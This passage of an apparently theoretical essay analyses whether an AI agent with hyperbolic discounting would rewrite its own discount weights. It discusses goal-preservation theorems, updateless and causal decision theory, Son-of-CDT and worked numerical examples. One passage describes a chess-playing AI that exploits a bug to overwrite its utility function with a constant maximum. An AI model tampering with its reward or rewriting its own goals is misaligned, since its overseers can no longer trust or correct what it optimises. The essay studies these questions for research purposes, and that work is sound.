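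Miller and Yampolskiy also describe the rewrite without a formula. The agent could make its future self's utility function depend entirely on what that self thinks its past self wanted at the time of the modification. If the successor remembers D correctly, it makes the same choices as a successor with the formula built in. If it misremembers D, it will pursue the wrong weights. The built-in formula avoids this risk because the successor doesn't have to remember what it used to want.

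Under the assumptions above, the derivation also supports abramdemski's conjecture that a perfectly self-modifying agent would fix its hyperbolic discount curve to a point in time.

### Why no single δ will do

An exponential successor is also time-consistent and follows a simpler rule, but no discount factor δ makes it the right successor for an agent whose weights are 1/(1 + t).

On Monday, day 0, the agent gives day 2 two-thirds as much weight as day 1, so it might write δ = 2/3 into its successor. The successor would then agree with Monday's self about trade-offs between days 1 and 2. But if the successor can have 16 on day 9 or 20 on day 10, then on day 9 it values the 20 at ⅔ × 20 = 13.3 and takes the 16. Monday's self gives those days weights of 1/10 and 1/11, which makes the 16 worth 1.6 and the 20 worth 1.82, so it wanted the successor to wait.

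Monday's self could avoid this mistake by giving its successor δ = 10/11, the ratio of its own weights on days 10 and 9. Now suppose the successor can have 16 on day 1 or 20 on day 2. On day 1 it values the 20 at 18.2, so it waits. But Monday's self values the 16 at ½ × 16 = 8 and the 20 at ⅓ × 20 = 6.7, so it would want the successor to take the 16.

| Successor | 16 on day 1 or 20 on day 2 | 16 on day 9 or 20 on day 10 |
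|---|---|---|
| What Monday's self wants | takes 16 | waits for 20 |
| Calendar-indexed weights | takes 16 | waits for 20 |
| Exponential, δ = 2/3 | takes 16 | takes 16 |
| Exponential, δ = 10/11 | waits for 20 | waits for 20 |
| No rewrite (sliding hyperbola) | takes 16 | takes 16 |

No compromise between the two values of δ helps. To take the 16 on day 1, an exponential successor needs a δ below 16/20, or 0.8, and to wait on day 9 it needs a δ above 0.8. At exactly 0.8 it would be indifferent both times and might happen to choose correctly, but small changes to the rewards rule this out. If waiting yields 21 in the first choice and 19 in the second, Monday's self still wants the 16 on day 1 and the 19 on day 10, but a successor with δ = 0.8 would get both choices wrong.

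Any successor with time-invariant preferences has this problem, including one that discounts exponentially. On both day 1 and day 9, the successor chooses between 16 now and 20 tomorrow. Time-invariant preferences depend only on the delay, so the successor must choose the same way on both days, but Monday's self wants it to choose differently. The calendar-indexed agent does treat the two days differently.

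### Consistent but not stationary

Rasmusen shows how to convert a hyperbola into a list of yearly discount factors by dividing each weight by the one before it. For a curve with κ = 0.1 the factors are 0.91, 0.92, 0.92, 0.93, 0.93 and 0.94. With κ = 1 the factors rise much faster:

| Step between days | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | … | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 | … | 10/11 |

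Monday's self wants its successor to use exactly this list. An exponential successor uses the same discount factor at every step, so it can match the list at one step at most. With δ = 2/3, it is as patient as Monday's self wants between days 1 and 2 but too impatient at every later step.

The calendar-indexed successor is time-consistent because the factor for each step never changes. On day 0 the weight on day 10 is 10/11 of the weight on day 9, and it is still 10/11 when day 9 arrives. The successor's preferences are not stationary, because the factors for different steps are not equal. On day 0 it prefers 16 on day 1 to 20 on day 2, but if both rewards are delayed by eight days, it prefers the 20. Since its preferences are time-consistent but not stationary, Halevy's proposition implies that they are not time-invariant.

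The agent on day 0 doesn't consider its successor's lack of stationarity a defect. A stationary successor would make the same tradeoff between days 9 and 10 as between days 1 and 2, and the agent doesn't want that.

### What the rewrite adds to foresight

A sophisticated agent can use its foresight to avoid some bad outcomes without changing its preferences, but it may still get less than it could by rewriting them.

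Lattimore and Hutter give an example with three steps. At step 1, the agent can take a reward of 4 and get nothing afterwards, or take 1 and continue to step 2. There it chooses between 3 immediately and 1 followed by 3 at step 3. At step 1, it weights rewards at the three steps by 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it will weight rewards at the last two steps by 3 and 1.

| Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value by the weights of step 1 |
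|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0 | 8 |
| 1, 3, 0 | 5 |
| 1, 1, 3 | 9 |

The first self most prefers rewards of 1, 1 and 3, which it values at 9. But at step 2, the later self values an immediate 3 at 9 and continuing the plan at 6, so it would take the immediate 3. A naive agent therefore starts the plan but ends up with rewards worth only 5 to the first self. A sophisticated agent predicts this and takes the 4 at the start, which the first self values at 8. If the first self could lock in its own weights, the later self would value the immediate 3 at 3 and continuing the plan at 7, so it would continue and the first self would get its 9.

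Foresight can also leave the outcome unsettled. In another of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the agent cares equally about the current step and the next one, and about nothing later. It can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on. At every step, a naive agent prefers to wait one more step for the slightly larger reward, so it waits forever and gets nothing.

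If the agent is sophisticated, its selves can settle into either of two stable patterns. In one, the selves at even-numbered steps are prepared to collect the reward, so the first self waits and gets 2/3 at step 2. In the other, the selves at odd-numbered steps are prepared to collect, so the first self takes 1/2 immediately, because the second self would leave the reward until step 3, which the first self doesn't care about. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the first self could choose the better pattern because it moves first, but they find it surprising how little the general question of how selves would agree on a pattern has been studied. They count this as another reason to use time-consistent weights.

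With a rewrite, the first self doesn't depend on any such agreement. It gives steps 1 and 2 a weight of 1 and every later step a weight of 0, and its successor collects 2/3 at step 2. The successor is indifferent to everything from step 3 onwards, because the first self never cared about those steps and the rewrite preserves only what it cares about.

### A cake eaten over four days

A small version of Strotz's problem of using up a fixed stock shows how much the rewrite is worth. An agent has 100 units of cake to eat over four days, and on day 0 it weights the days 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Its utility on each day is the natural logarithm of what it eats, so doubling a day's portion always adds the same amount of utility, whatever its original size.

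With logarithmic utility, the marginal utility of cake on a given day is the day's weight divided by its portion. As in Strotz's problem, the best plan makes marginal utility equal across days, so the portions are proportional to the weights. The weights add up to 25/12, so each unit of weight gets 48 units of cake, and the portions are 48, 24, 16 and 12. A successor with calendar-indexed weights eats these amounts.

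Without a rewrite, the agent eats 48 on day 0 as planned and has 52 left. On day 1, its weights on the remaining days are 1, 1/2 and 1/3 instead of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. It now wants to eat 6/11 of what is left, so it eats 28.4 instead of the planned 24. On day 2, it wants two-thirds of the remaining 23.6 and eats 15.8, which leaves 7.9 for day 3.

Now suppose that an exponential successor takes over from day 1 and divides the 52. The last column values each outcome by day 0's weights:

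| Successor | Day 0 | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Value on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar-indexed weights | 48 | 24 | 16 | 12 | 7.006 |
| Exponential, δ = 3/4 | 48 | 22.5 | 16.9 | 12.6 | 7.004 |
| No rewrite | 48 | 28.4 | 15.8 | 7.9 | 6.979 |
| Exponential, δ = 1/2 | 48 | 29.7 | 14.9 | 7.4 | 6.968 |

The successor with δ = 1/2 is time-consistent, but for the agent on day 0 it is worse than no rewrite. An agent could easily choose it by mistake, since 1/2 is the factor it applies to tomorrow. Strotz asked whether people who are taught to discount exponentially should use the rate at which their true discount function falls at the present moment, and why that rate would be the right one. In the cake example it isn't, because day 0's self discounts steeply only between today and tomorrow, while the successor would discount that steeply from each later day to the next.

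The values in the last column are easier to interpret when converted into cake. On day 0 the agent would be equally happy with a full cake of 100 units and no rewrite, or a cake of 98.7 units and calendar-indexed weights. So it would give up at most 1.3 units for the rewrite. The successor with δ = 3/4 falls short of the best successor by only 0.09 of a unit. The best exponential successor has a δ of about 0.70 and falls short by 0.02, and any δ between about 0.53 and 0.92 is better than no rewrite.

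### Foresight and the cake

The row without a rewrite describes a naive agent. With logarithmic utility, a sophisticated agent would eat the same amounts. It knows that its later selves won't divide the leftover cake as it would like. But however they divide it, doubling the amount left over would add the same utility, so the sophisticated agent has no reason to leave more or less than a naive agent would.

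Robert Pollak proved this in 1968 for any discount function. *Who Saves More, the Naive or the Sophisticated Agent?* (Groneck, Ludwig and Zimper, 2024) extended his result to a family of utility functions with a parameter θ, which measures how strongly the agent resists moving consumption from one period to another. Logarithmic utility is the case θ = 1. The sophisticated agent saves at least as large a share of its wealth as the naive one if θ is above 1, and at most as large a share if θ is below 1. This holds whatever the discount function is, even though the discount function makes the agent inconsistent. The result does not carry over to models with uncertain wages or limits on borrowing.

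With logarithmic utility, the agent that keeps re-planning behaves as if it were time-consistent. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* describes a 1981 result by Donaldson and Selden, who showed that a single unchanging utility function can account for such an agent's path. In the cake example, an agent with fixed weights of 1, 0.59, 0.33 and 0.16 would never change its plan, and it would eat the same portions as the re-planning agent: 48, 28.4, 15.8 and 7.9.

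So if day 0's self gave its successor these weights, it would gain only consistency, and the outcome would still be worth 6.979 to it. It gains from a rewrite only when the successor divides the cake in a way closer to what day 0's self would like.

### Thirty days instead of four

In the four-day example, the rewrite is worth little and a well-chosen δ does almost as well as the ideal weights. Neither remains true over a longer period. Suppose the cake has to last thirty days, with weights of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/30. The table gives the part of the 100 units that the agent would give up on day 0 to have calendar-indexed weights instead of each alternative:

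| Alternative | Four days | Thirty days |
|---|---|---|
| No rewrite | 1.3 | 44 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.5 | 1.8 | 89 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.7 | 0.02 | 50 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.75 | 0.09 | 35 |
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | 1.0 | 3 |

Without a rewrite, each day's self eats at least a quarter of what is left, so little remains after two weeks. The last day gets about 0.0006 of a unit, whereas day 0's self wanted it to get 0.83. Such tiny portions are very bad under logarithmic utility, and this accounts for much of the 44. A different utility function could give a much smaller figure.

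A δ of about 0.7 is the best choice for four days, but over thirty days it is worse than leaving the agent alone. The best δ for thirty days is about 0.9. Over the longer period, more steps fall between distant days, where the agent's own factors are close to 1, so a single δ has to be higher to fit them. Before choosing δ, an agent that wanted an exponential successor would therefore have to know how long the cake must last. Calendar-indexed weights don't require this, because the same list, 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, is best for either period.

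## Does the rewrite keep the agent's goal or change it, and would it be repeated?

Replacing a sliding hyperbola with calendar-indexed weights seems to break a rule that AI theorists widely accept. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that an advanced AI would have a basic drive to preserve its utility function, the function by which it scores outcomes. An agent is more likely to reach a goal if its future self pursues the same goal, so changing the goal would usually work against what the agent now wants. Yet an agent that replaces its discount formula 1/(1 + t) with 1/(1 + t + m) gains by its own present standards.

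Omohundro allowed for exceptions, such as the agent that acquires a dislike of giving in to blackmail. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) proposes a general test, that a rational AGI should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to make it better off as judged by its current one. In the paper's main case, the AGI gains because other agents treat it better after the change, so those agents must be able to observe the change at least partly. An AGI that quickly became the most powerful being in the universe would therefore probably leave its utility function alone.

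A time-inconsistent agent passes the general test but doesn't fit this case. It would gain from the rewrite even if no other agents existed, because the gain comes from what its later self does. It could therefore be another exception to Omohundro's rule, depending on what counts as the agent's goal.

### The formula and the ranking

On Monday, the agent uses the formula "discount by distance from now" to rank dated outcomes, and it places a reward of 30 on Wednesday above a reward of 16 on Tuesday. On Tuesday, the same formula reverses the order of those two rewards. The agent therefore can't keep both the formula and Monday's ranking.

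| What the agent keeps | Formula on Tuesday | Ranking on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| The formula | 1/(1 + t), as on Monday | 16 on Tuesday above 30 on Wednesday |
| The ranking | 1/(1 + t + m), with m = 1 | 30 on Wednesday above 16 on Tuesday, as on Monday |

Sentences with the word "today" work the same way. Someone who says "it is raining today" on Monday and repeats the sentence on Tuesday is making a new claim, which may be false. To repeat Monday's claim, they have to change the words to "it rained yesterday".

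An exponential discounter never has to choose between keeping its formula and keeping its current ranking, because the formula gives the same ranking every day. Theorists who assume exponential discounting can therefore talk about preserving "the utility function" without specifying whether they mean the formula or the ranking.

Omohundro argues for having a future self that works towards the outcomes the agent wants now. On Monday, this agent wants the 30 on Wednesday, but a later self that kept the formula would take the 16 instead. The argument for preserving goals therefore supports the rewrite in this agent's case.

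### What the goal-preservation theorems assume

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a version of Omohundro's claim. His agent acts in steps. At each step it looks at its history and chooses both an action and the policy it will use at the next step, where a policy is a complete rule for choosing. By his Proposition 4, the agent always keeps its existing policy, under three assumptions:

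- It discounts by a constant factor γ at each step.
- The environment can neither read nor alter its program.
- It changes its policy only for a strict improvement.

The proof is by contradiction. If switching to another policy were strictly better, then after at least one possible next observation, the other policy would be worth more than the agent's own. Each policy's value at that point is the utility of the current step plus γ times the value of what follows. The current utility is the same for both, so it cancels, and so does γ. The other policy's choice at that point would therefore be better than the agent's own, which contradicts the fact that the agent's policy always makes the best choice available.

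The contradiction arises only if the earlier and later selves agree about which choice is best. A constant γ guarantees this agreement, but hyperbolic discounting that restarts from the present at each step does not. The agent's current policy takes the 16 on Tuesday because that is best by Tuesday's weights, but waiting is better by Monday's weights. So on Monday the agent has a strict reason to switch to a policy that waits.

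Hibbard first allows sliding discount functions of any shape whose weights have a finite sum. When he turns to self-modification, he replaces them with a constant discount factor γ, because his recursive formula for a policy's value requires it. He concludes that the agent will change neither its utility function nor its discounting, but he has shown this only for agents that already discount exponentially.

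The factor doesn't have to be the same at every step, though. The calendar-indexed successor's factors rise from step to step, but all its selves use the same list. At any given step, both policies have the same factor, so it still cancels and the rest of the proof holds. The total value must still be finite. Hibbard's argument therefore applies to the agent after the rewrite but not before it.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, examined when goal preservation fails. Their agents also have a constant γ, and can replace their policy or their utility function at any step. They compare three ways of valuing such a change:

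- A hedonistic agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then.
- An ignorant agent judges the future by its current utility function, but doesn't take into account that the change will affect how it behaves.
- A realistic agent judges the future by its current utility function and correctly predicts how it will behave.

In their example, an AI that plays chess through a text interface finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible score. A hedonistic agent makes the change. An ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might make this change or a more damaging one by accident. A realistic agent refuses, because its later self would no longer care about winning and would play worse.

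Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by its original utility function. Unlike Hibbard, they don't need to assume that the agent keeps its policy when a change would make no difference. The agent may change its policy often, but the changes are essentially harmless.

The agent that rewrites its discounting is realistic in the sense that it judges the future by its current preferences and foresees what its later selves will do. This reasoning leads an agent with a constant γ to leave its preferences as they are, because its later self will share them anyway, but it leads an agent with sliding weights to rewrite them. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar case, in which an agent's utility function changes as it learns what to value. If such an agent is realistic, it will want to turn itself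 into an agent that doesn't learn, because its preferences would also change if it did nothing.

Monday's self could not solve the problem by adopting the viewpoint of its later selves, as a hedonistic agent does. If it scored each day by the weights it would have on that day, it could raise its score by giving its successor larger weights, without getting more reward.

### Whether the successor would rewrite itself again

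On Tuesday the successor could move its reference date forward, so that Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday had weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. It would then take Tuesday's 16, which it currently values at 8, instead of Wednesday's 30, which it currently values at 10. By its current weights, it would therefore lose 2 by moving the date, the same amount Monday's self gained from the original rewrite. Since it currently gives Tuesday's rewards a weight of 1/2, it would give up almost 4 that day to prevent the change.

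The same reasoning applies on every later day. The successor wants its weights tomorrow to be proportional to its weights today, and they will be if it does nothing. An agent that cares only about dated rewards therefore has a reason to fix its weights once, but not again. It has to fix the weights themselves, because an agent that adopted the habit of resetting its weights to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on each morning, counting from that morning, would still be a sliding agent.

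The successor could have reasons to edit its code that don't come from a conflict between its present and future weights. For example, it might replace the formula with a stored table of weights or adopt a faster procedure that leads to the same choices. It might also gain from a change that other agents can see.

The agent fixes only its weights, so its beliefs still change as it learns. Monday's self wants them to change, since it would have used the new information too. But when a sliding agent's weight on Wednesday rises from 1/3 to 1/2, the agent has learned only that a day has passed, which Monday's self knew would happen.

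Hibbard argues that his result still allows learning, because an agent that never changes its policy can update its model of the world as part of that policy. The agent checks which model best fits its history. It can't assess a more accurate model by predicting the results of adopting it, because it would have to use its existing model to make the prediction. He thinks prediction is the right way to assess a change in the utility function or in discounting.

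### Agents that trust their later selves

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, ask more generally which properties an agent would keep if it could modify itself. They say a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to change them. They treat an agent as a series of agent-moments, each making one decision. One moment trusts another if, given a particular set of possible modifications, it would not prefer to modify the other. By this definition, the sliding agent's Monday self doesn't trust its Tuesday self, but every moment of the calendar-indexed agent trusts the ones that follow.

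Their theorems are about updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it made its observations. In one version of the theory, the agent chooses a whole policy at once. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying policy if its utility depends only on its behaviour and not on how it reaches its decisions. For any self-modifying policy, another policy produces the same behaviour without self-modification, and the two are equally good under this assumption. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because an agent that makes all its choices at once doesn't really have to trust a later self.

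In the other version, the agent chooses its response to one observation at a time, which can leave it with a bad combination of choices. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button, and then choose again after someone has erased its memory of the first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it does better by pressing red this time too, so it can end up with $5 instead of $10. It would therefore have a reason to become an agent that chooses whole policies.

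Demski and colleagues exclude such coordination problems by assumption. They then prove that the agent doesn't strictly prefer any self-modifying action, even though it can't predict exactly what its later self will do. It only needs to know that its later self will follow the same decision rule. Monday's self is in a similar position after a perfect rewrite, since it can rely on its successor's weights without knowing which choices will come up. However, the theorem holds only if each self-modification changes just one response and the agent can judge how good its best later choice will be without knowing what that choice is. Demski and colleagues describe their results as mathematical sketches.

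All of these theorems use a single utility function for every decision. That function could include calendar-indexed weights, but no single function of dated outcomes can represent a sliding agent's preferences on different days. The theorems therefore apply only once the agent has fixed its weights, as do those of Hibbard and of Everitt and colleagues.

Updateless agents go further than the rewritten agent, because they also keep using their original probabilities to make decisions. The standard example is counterfactual mugging, in which Omega, a perfect predictor of people, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the agent has seen heads, paying only loses it money. But before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average, so the earlier self would want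 the later self to pay even after seeing heads. In the idealized rewrite, nobody predicts or reacts to the agent's preferences, so Monday's self is happy for its successor to act on whatever it learns. If there were predictors like Omega, Monday's self might want to restrict how its successor used some of its evidence.

### The causal decision theorist who rewrites itself

Predictors also give some agents a reason to rewrite their decision rule, and the new rule can depend on the date of the rewrite. An agent that follows causal decision theory judges an action by what the action would cause. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor called Omega offers the agent a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. Omega has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted the agent would take both. The agent's choice can't affect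 what is already in the opaque box, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes and gets only $1,000.

This agent conflicts with its later self, much as the Monday and Tuesday selves conflict. In *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, Yudkowsky imagines that before Omega arrives, the agent pays $100 for an assistant who will threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. Later, the agent would pay another $100 to make the assistant go away.

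Suppose the agent becomes able to rewrite its code at 7am, and Omega will make its prediction at 9am. If Omega bases the prediction on a scan of the agent at 8am, the rewrite can affect the prediction, so the agent wants its successor to take only the opaque box. If Omega uses a scan from 6am, the rewrite comes too late to affect the prediction, so the agent wants its successor to take both boxes, since that yields $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains. Omega may be equally accurate in both cases, because it can work out from the 6am scan how the agent will rewrite itself.

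Theorists call the resulting agent Son-of-CDT. In a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate but each has a reason to defect, it will cooperate with a copy made after 7am but defect against one made earlier. Arbital's *Son of CDT* adds that any agents it creates will treat the same moment as special. The calendar-indexed agent treats the date of its rewrite in a similar way. On Thursday it still counts m from Monday, and so would any successor it built that day. Both agents preserve the standpoint of a single moment, which for Son-of-CDT means keeping its 7am view of what it could still affect.

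*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) gives an example in which this standpoint is costly. A researcher has a computer virus that will cost both the researcher and a trading AI at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if sure that the AI will pay. An AI that follows causal decision theory would pay once the virus was out, so the researcher releases it. In a variant called Retro Blackmail, the AI can rewrite itself after the researcher has copied its code but before the researcher decides. The AI still doesn't rewrite itself to refuse payment. It reasons that the researcher will base the prediction on the copied code, which it can no longer change, so refusing would only make it lose more if the virus came.

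Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere, including in the minds of those who predict it. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes the theory as "so far as we know, reflectively stable in fair problems". An agent that already followed it would so have no reason to switch to another theory, and no date would have special importance.

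A causal decision theorist choosing a successor at 7am would write Son-of-CDT, which takes both boxes if Omega's scan was at 6am. Whatever Omega has put in the opaque box because of that scan, a successor that takes both boxes gets $1,000 more. Some object that the agent would do better to create a successor that takes only the opaque box even then, since that kind of agent ends up with more money. But at 7am a causal decision theorist doesn't regard the extra money as an effect of its choice of successor. The objection would succeed if creating a successor caused Omega to make a new prediction, but that prediction would depend on something that happened after 7am, so Son-of-CDT would take only the opaque box too.

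The description therefore still holds despite this objection, but it is less well established than the derivation of calendar-indexed weights. Yudkowsky presents it as what logical decision theorists generally think, and a comment quoted in a discussion of *can you control the past* accepts it only "insofar as we understand Son-of-CDT well enough to talk about its behavior". The successor also depends on which problems the agent expects to face. If the agent expected large rewards for agents that choose the first option in alphabetical order, it might turn itself into one.

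Another difference is that decision theories can be compared by a common standard, money. Yudkowsky criticizes causal decision theory because its followers end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. But total reward is not a neutral standard for an agent that discounts. The calendar-indexed agent takes 16 on day 1 over 20 on day 2 because it cares when rewards arrive, so its smaller total doesn't show that it chose badly.

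### Is the sliding agent irrational?

Suppose that on Monday the sliding agent pays 1 to arrange a fine for taking the 16, expecting the fine to make its Tuesday self wait. On Tuesday it pays 0.5 to cancel the fine and takes the 16. It would have been better off making neither payment. Yudkowsky notes that behavioural economists regard paying to flip a switch and then paying to flip it back as a sign of irrationality.

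Brian Hedden's theory of time-slice rationality provides a defence. As DiGiovanni explains it, you now and you later are different decision-makers, and each should do what is best from its own perspective. A sequence of choices can therefore lead to a certain loss without anyone having acted irrationally, because no single self chose the sequence. DiGiovanni mainly discusses selves that share the same values but have different evidence. The selves of a sliding agent also disagree about how much each date matters, so their perspectives differ even more.

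If this is right, disagreement between its selves doesn't by itself make the sliding agent irrational. But Monday's self still has a motive for the rewrite, because its gain depended only on Monday's weights, not on any assumption that an agent ought to be consistent over time. DiGiovanni accepts that if an earlier self really can bind a later one to an action that avoids such a loss, it ought to do so.

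DiGiovanni adds that an intention isn't enough to bind a later self. If Monday's self only resolves to wait, Tuesday's self is no more obliged to comply than other people are to follow a social norm because someone has endorsed it. The rewrite doesn't rely on obligation, because it makes waiting the best option from the later self's own perspective.

DiGiovanni also objects to arguments that appeal to commitments an earlier self would have wanted when no such self existed. A related point applies to earlier selves that did exist but didn't bind later ones. On Sunday, the agent gave Wednesday more weight relative to Tuesday than it does on Monday, and it would have liked that ratio to last. But if it didn't rewrite itself on Sunday, it has no reason to restore that ratio on Monday and will lock in its current one.

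## How would the rewritten agent behave as time passes?

After a perfect rewrite, the agent never changes its ranking of dated rewards, but it may still choose differently on different days when offered the same amounts after the same delays. An agent with hyperbolic weights and κ = 1 that rewrites itself on Monday would rather have 10 that day than 12 on Tuesday, but on the following Sunday it would wait a day to get 12 instead of 10.

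How the successor treats delays at a given age depends on the discount function it started with. When m periods have passed since the rewrite, it gives an immediate reward a weight of D(m) and a reward t periods away a weight of D(t + m). Compared with an immediate reward, the later one therefore counts for

D(t + m) / D(m).

Dividing every weight by D(m) doesn't affect the agent's choices, and it makes different ages easy to compare:

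| Discounting before the rewrite | Weight at delay t, at age m (present = 1) |
|---|---|
| Exponential | δᵗ |
| Quasi-hyperbolic | δᵗ, from age 1 onwards |
| Hyperbolic | 1/(1 + κ′t), where κ′ = κ/(1 + κm) |
| Equal weight on the next H periods, none after | 1 if t is below H − m, otherwise 0 |

### Exponential and quasi-hyperbolic agents

For an agent that discounts exponentially, δᵗ⁺ᵐ divided by δᵐ is δᵗ, so its age doesn't affect how it weighs later rewards against earlier ones. The rewrite changes nothing, so the agent has no reason to make it.

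A quasi-hyperbolic agent with β = 0.8 and δ = 0.96 applies a discount factor of 0.768 to the first period and 0.96 to each later one. If the agent fixes its weights on Monday, only Monday keeps the extra weight given to the present. From Tuesday on, the rewritten agent discounts exponentially with δ = 0.96.

Without the rewrite, the premium would move to Tuesday. If offered 10 that day or 12 on Wednesday, the agent would value the 12 at only 9.2 and take the 10. The rewritten agent values the 12 at 11.5 and waits. Even after the rewrite, though, the agent would still take 10 on Monday over 12 on Tuesday, so it would be patient only from Tuesday onward.

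For a quasi-hyperbolic agent, then, the two candidate answers coincide from the next period on, provided the agent chooses a δ of 0.96 and not the 0.768 it applies between today and tomorrow. The length of a period also matters, because if the "present" in the agent's discount function lasts a month, its impatience lasts until the end of that month.

### The hyperbolic agent becomes more patient

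The hyperbolic agent's weight at age m is 1/(1 + κ(t + m)). The denominator can be split into two factors:

1 + κm + κt = (1 + κm) × (1 + κ′t), where κ′ = κ/(1 + κm).

The first factor is the same for every future date, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. The second is the denominator of an ordinary hyperbola with a smaller κ. The successor therefore always discounts hyperbolically, but its curve gets flatter every day. With κ = 1 per day at the rewrite, it changes as follows:

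| Days since the rewrite | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current κ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Value now of 1 tomorrow | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| Value now of 1 in 100 days | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.048 | 0.091 | 0.5 |

The formula is simpler in terms of 1/κ, the delay at which a reward loses half its value. For an agent with κ = 1, this delay is one day at the rewrite and grows by one day every day. An agent that starts with κ = 0.1 has a delay of ten days, so its preferences match those of an agent that started with κ = 1 nine days earlier. After a few years, the two starting values lead to almost the same preferences.

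The successor never becomes an exponential discounter. At age 99, it applies a discount factor of 0.990 to a one-day wait. It values a reward 100 days away at 0.5 of its immediate value, whereas an exponential agent with the same one-day factor would value it at 0.37.

*General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) studies weights that fall as a power of the agent's age, such as 1/k² at step k. An agent with these weights never has to abandon a plan, and how far it looks ahead grows in proportion to its age. Hutter finds this growth natural, since people aged k seldom seem to plan more than about k years ahead.

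He also sees a practical advantage in a growing horizon. For any fixed horizon, some task requires a longer one: looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess. An exponential agent's horizon is fixed, and with a discount factor of 0.95 it gives little weight to anything more than 10 to 20 steps away. In bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards, an exponential agent may settle on a worse option because further testing isn't worth the immediate reward it would give up. An agent with weights of 1/k² finds more testing worthwhile as its horizon grows, and in the long run it performs as well as if it had known the best option from the start.

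*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) simulated agents that could take a reward of 4 at every step, or forgo it for several steps to earn 1,000. At one setting of κ, the sliding hyperbolic agent planned at every step to take the 4 once more and then go for the 1,000, so it never did. An agent with weights of 1/k^1.01, fixed to the step number, took the 4 for about the first 100 steps, then sometimes went for the 1,000, and eventually always did.

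These runs illustrate procrastination and growing patience, but they are weak evidence for the theory. Given the weights and rewards that Lamont and colleagues report, both agents should have pursued the 1,000 from the start. The approximate planning algorithm may have caused the delays.

### Copies that rewrite on different dates

Suppose two copies of an agent both have sliding hyperbolic weights with κ = 1. Copy A rewrites itself on day 0 and copy B on day 10. They then consider a choice between getting 10 on day 11 and getting 12 on day 12.

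| | Weight on day 11 | Weight on day 12 | Value of the 10 | Value of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | 1/12 | 1/13 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Copy B | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5 | 4 |

A prefers the 12 and B prefers the 10, although they had the same discount function before either was rewritten. Each is time-consistent, so neither will change its mind about these rewards. If A were due to receive the 10 and B the 12, both would gain by swapping.

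The copies agree more often about later choices because the ten-day difference becomes small relative to their ages. On day 100, A applies a factor of 0.990 to a one-day wait and B applies 0.989. They still differ noticeably over long delays. A values a reward 100 days away at 0.50 times the value of an immediate one, and B values it at 0.48 times.

With other discount functions, the reference date may not matter. Copies that discount exponentially always agree. Quasi-hyperbolic copies that rewrote themselves on days 0 and 10 would agree about all rewards from day 11 onwards, because by then both would discount exponentially with the same δ.

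Copies that rewrite themselves at the same moment can also disagree later if they measure m with their own clocks. Miller and Yampolskiy imagine an AGI that sends a clone to explore another solar system. Less time passes for the clone because it travels fast, so it may return with different preferences. To keep the numbers small, suppose ten days have passed at home and two on the clone's clock, and each can have 10 now or 12 tomorrow. The copy at home values the 12 at 11 and waits, while the clone values it at 9 and takes the 10.

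### A moving horizon becomes a deadline

Some agents give equal weight to the next H steps, counting the current one, and ignore everything later. Lattimore and Hutter call this constant horizon discounting. The horizon normally moves forward with each step, but if the agent fixes its weights at step 1, the last step it cares about will always be step H.

In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the reward grows from 1/2 to 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and the agent has H = 2. Without a rewrite, the agent waits forever and earns nothing, while the rewritten agent collects 2/3 at step 2.

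A longer horizon wouldn't help the unmodified agent. With H = 10, it would always see its best reward nine steps away and would never collect it. The rewritten agent would collect 10/11 at step 10.

But a deadline also has drawbacks. At step 10, the rewritten agent would refuse to give up 0.01 for any reward at step 11, however large. The unmodified agent would accept, because step 11 would by then be within its horizon. Two copies that fixed a ten-step horizon at different times would also have different deadlines, and the copy with the earlier deadline would be indifferent to rewards after it, even if the other copy still cared about them.

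After the deadline, every plan is worth zero to the agent, so its preferences no longer determine what it does. It might stop, repeat its last action or act at random, depending on how its program breaks ties. Lattimore and Hutter's definition of discounting requires at least one current or future step to have a positive weight, so their theorems don't apply to an agent past its deadline. The agent may still exist and control resources, but it has no reason to seek or resist another rewrite.

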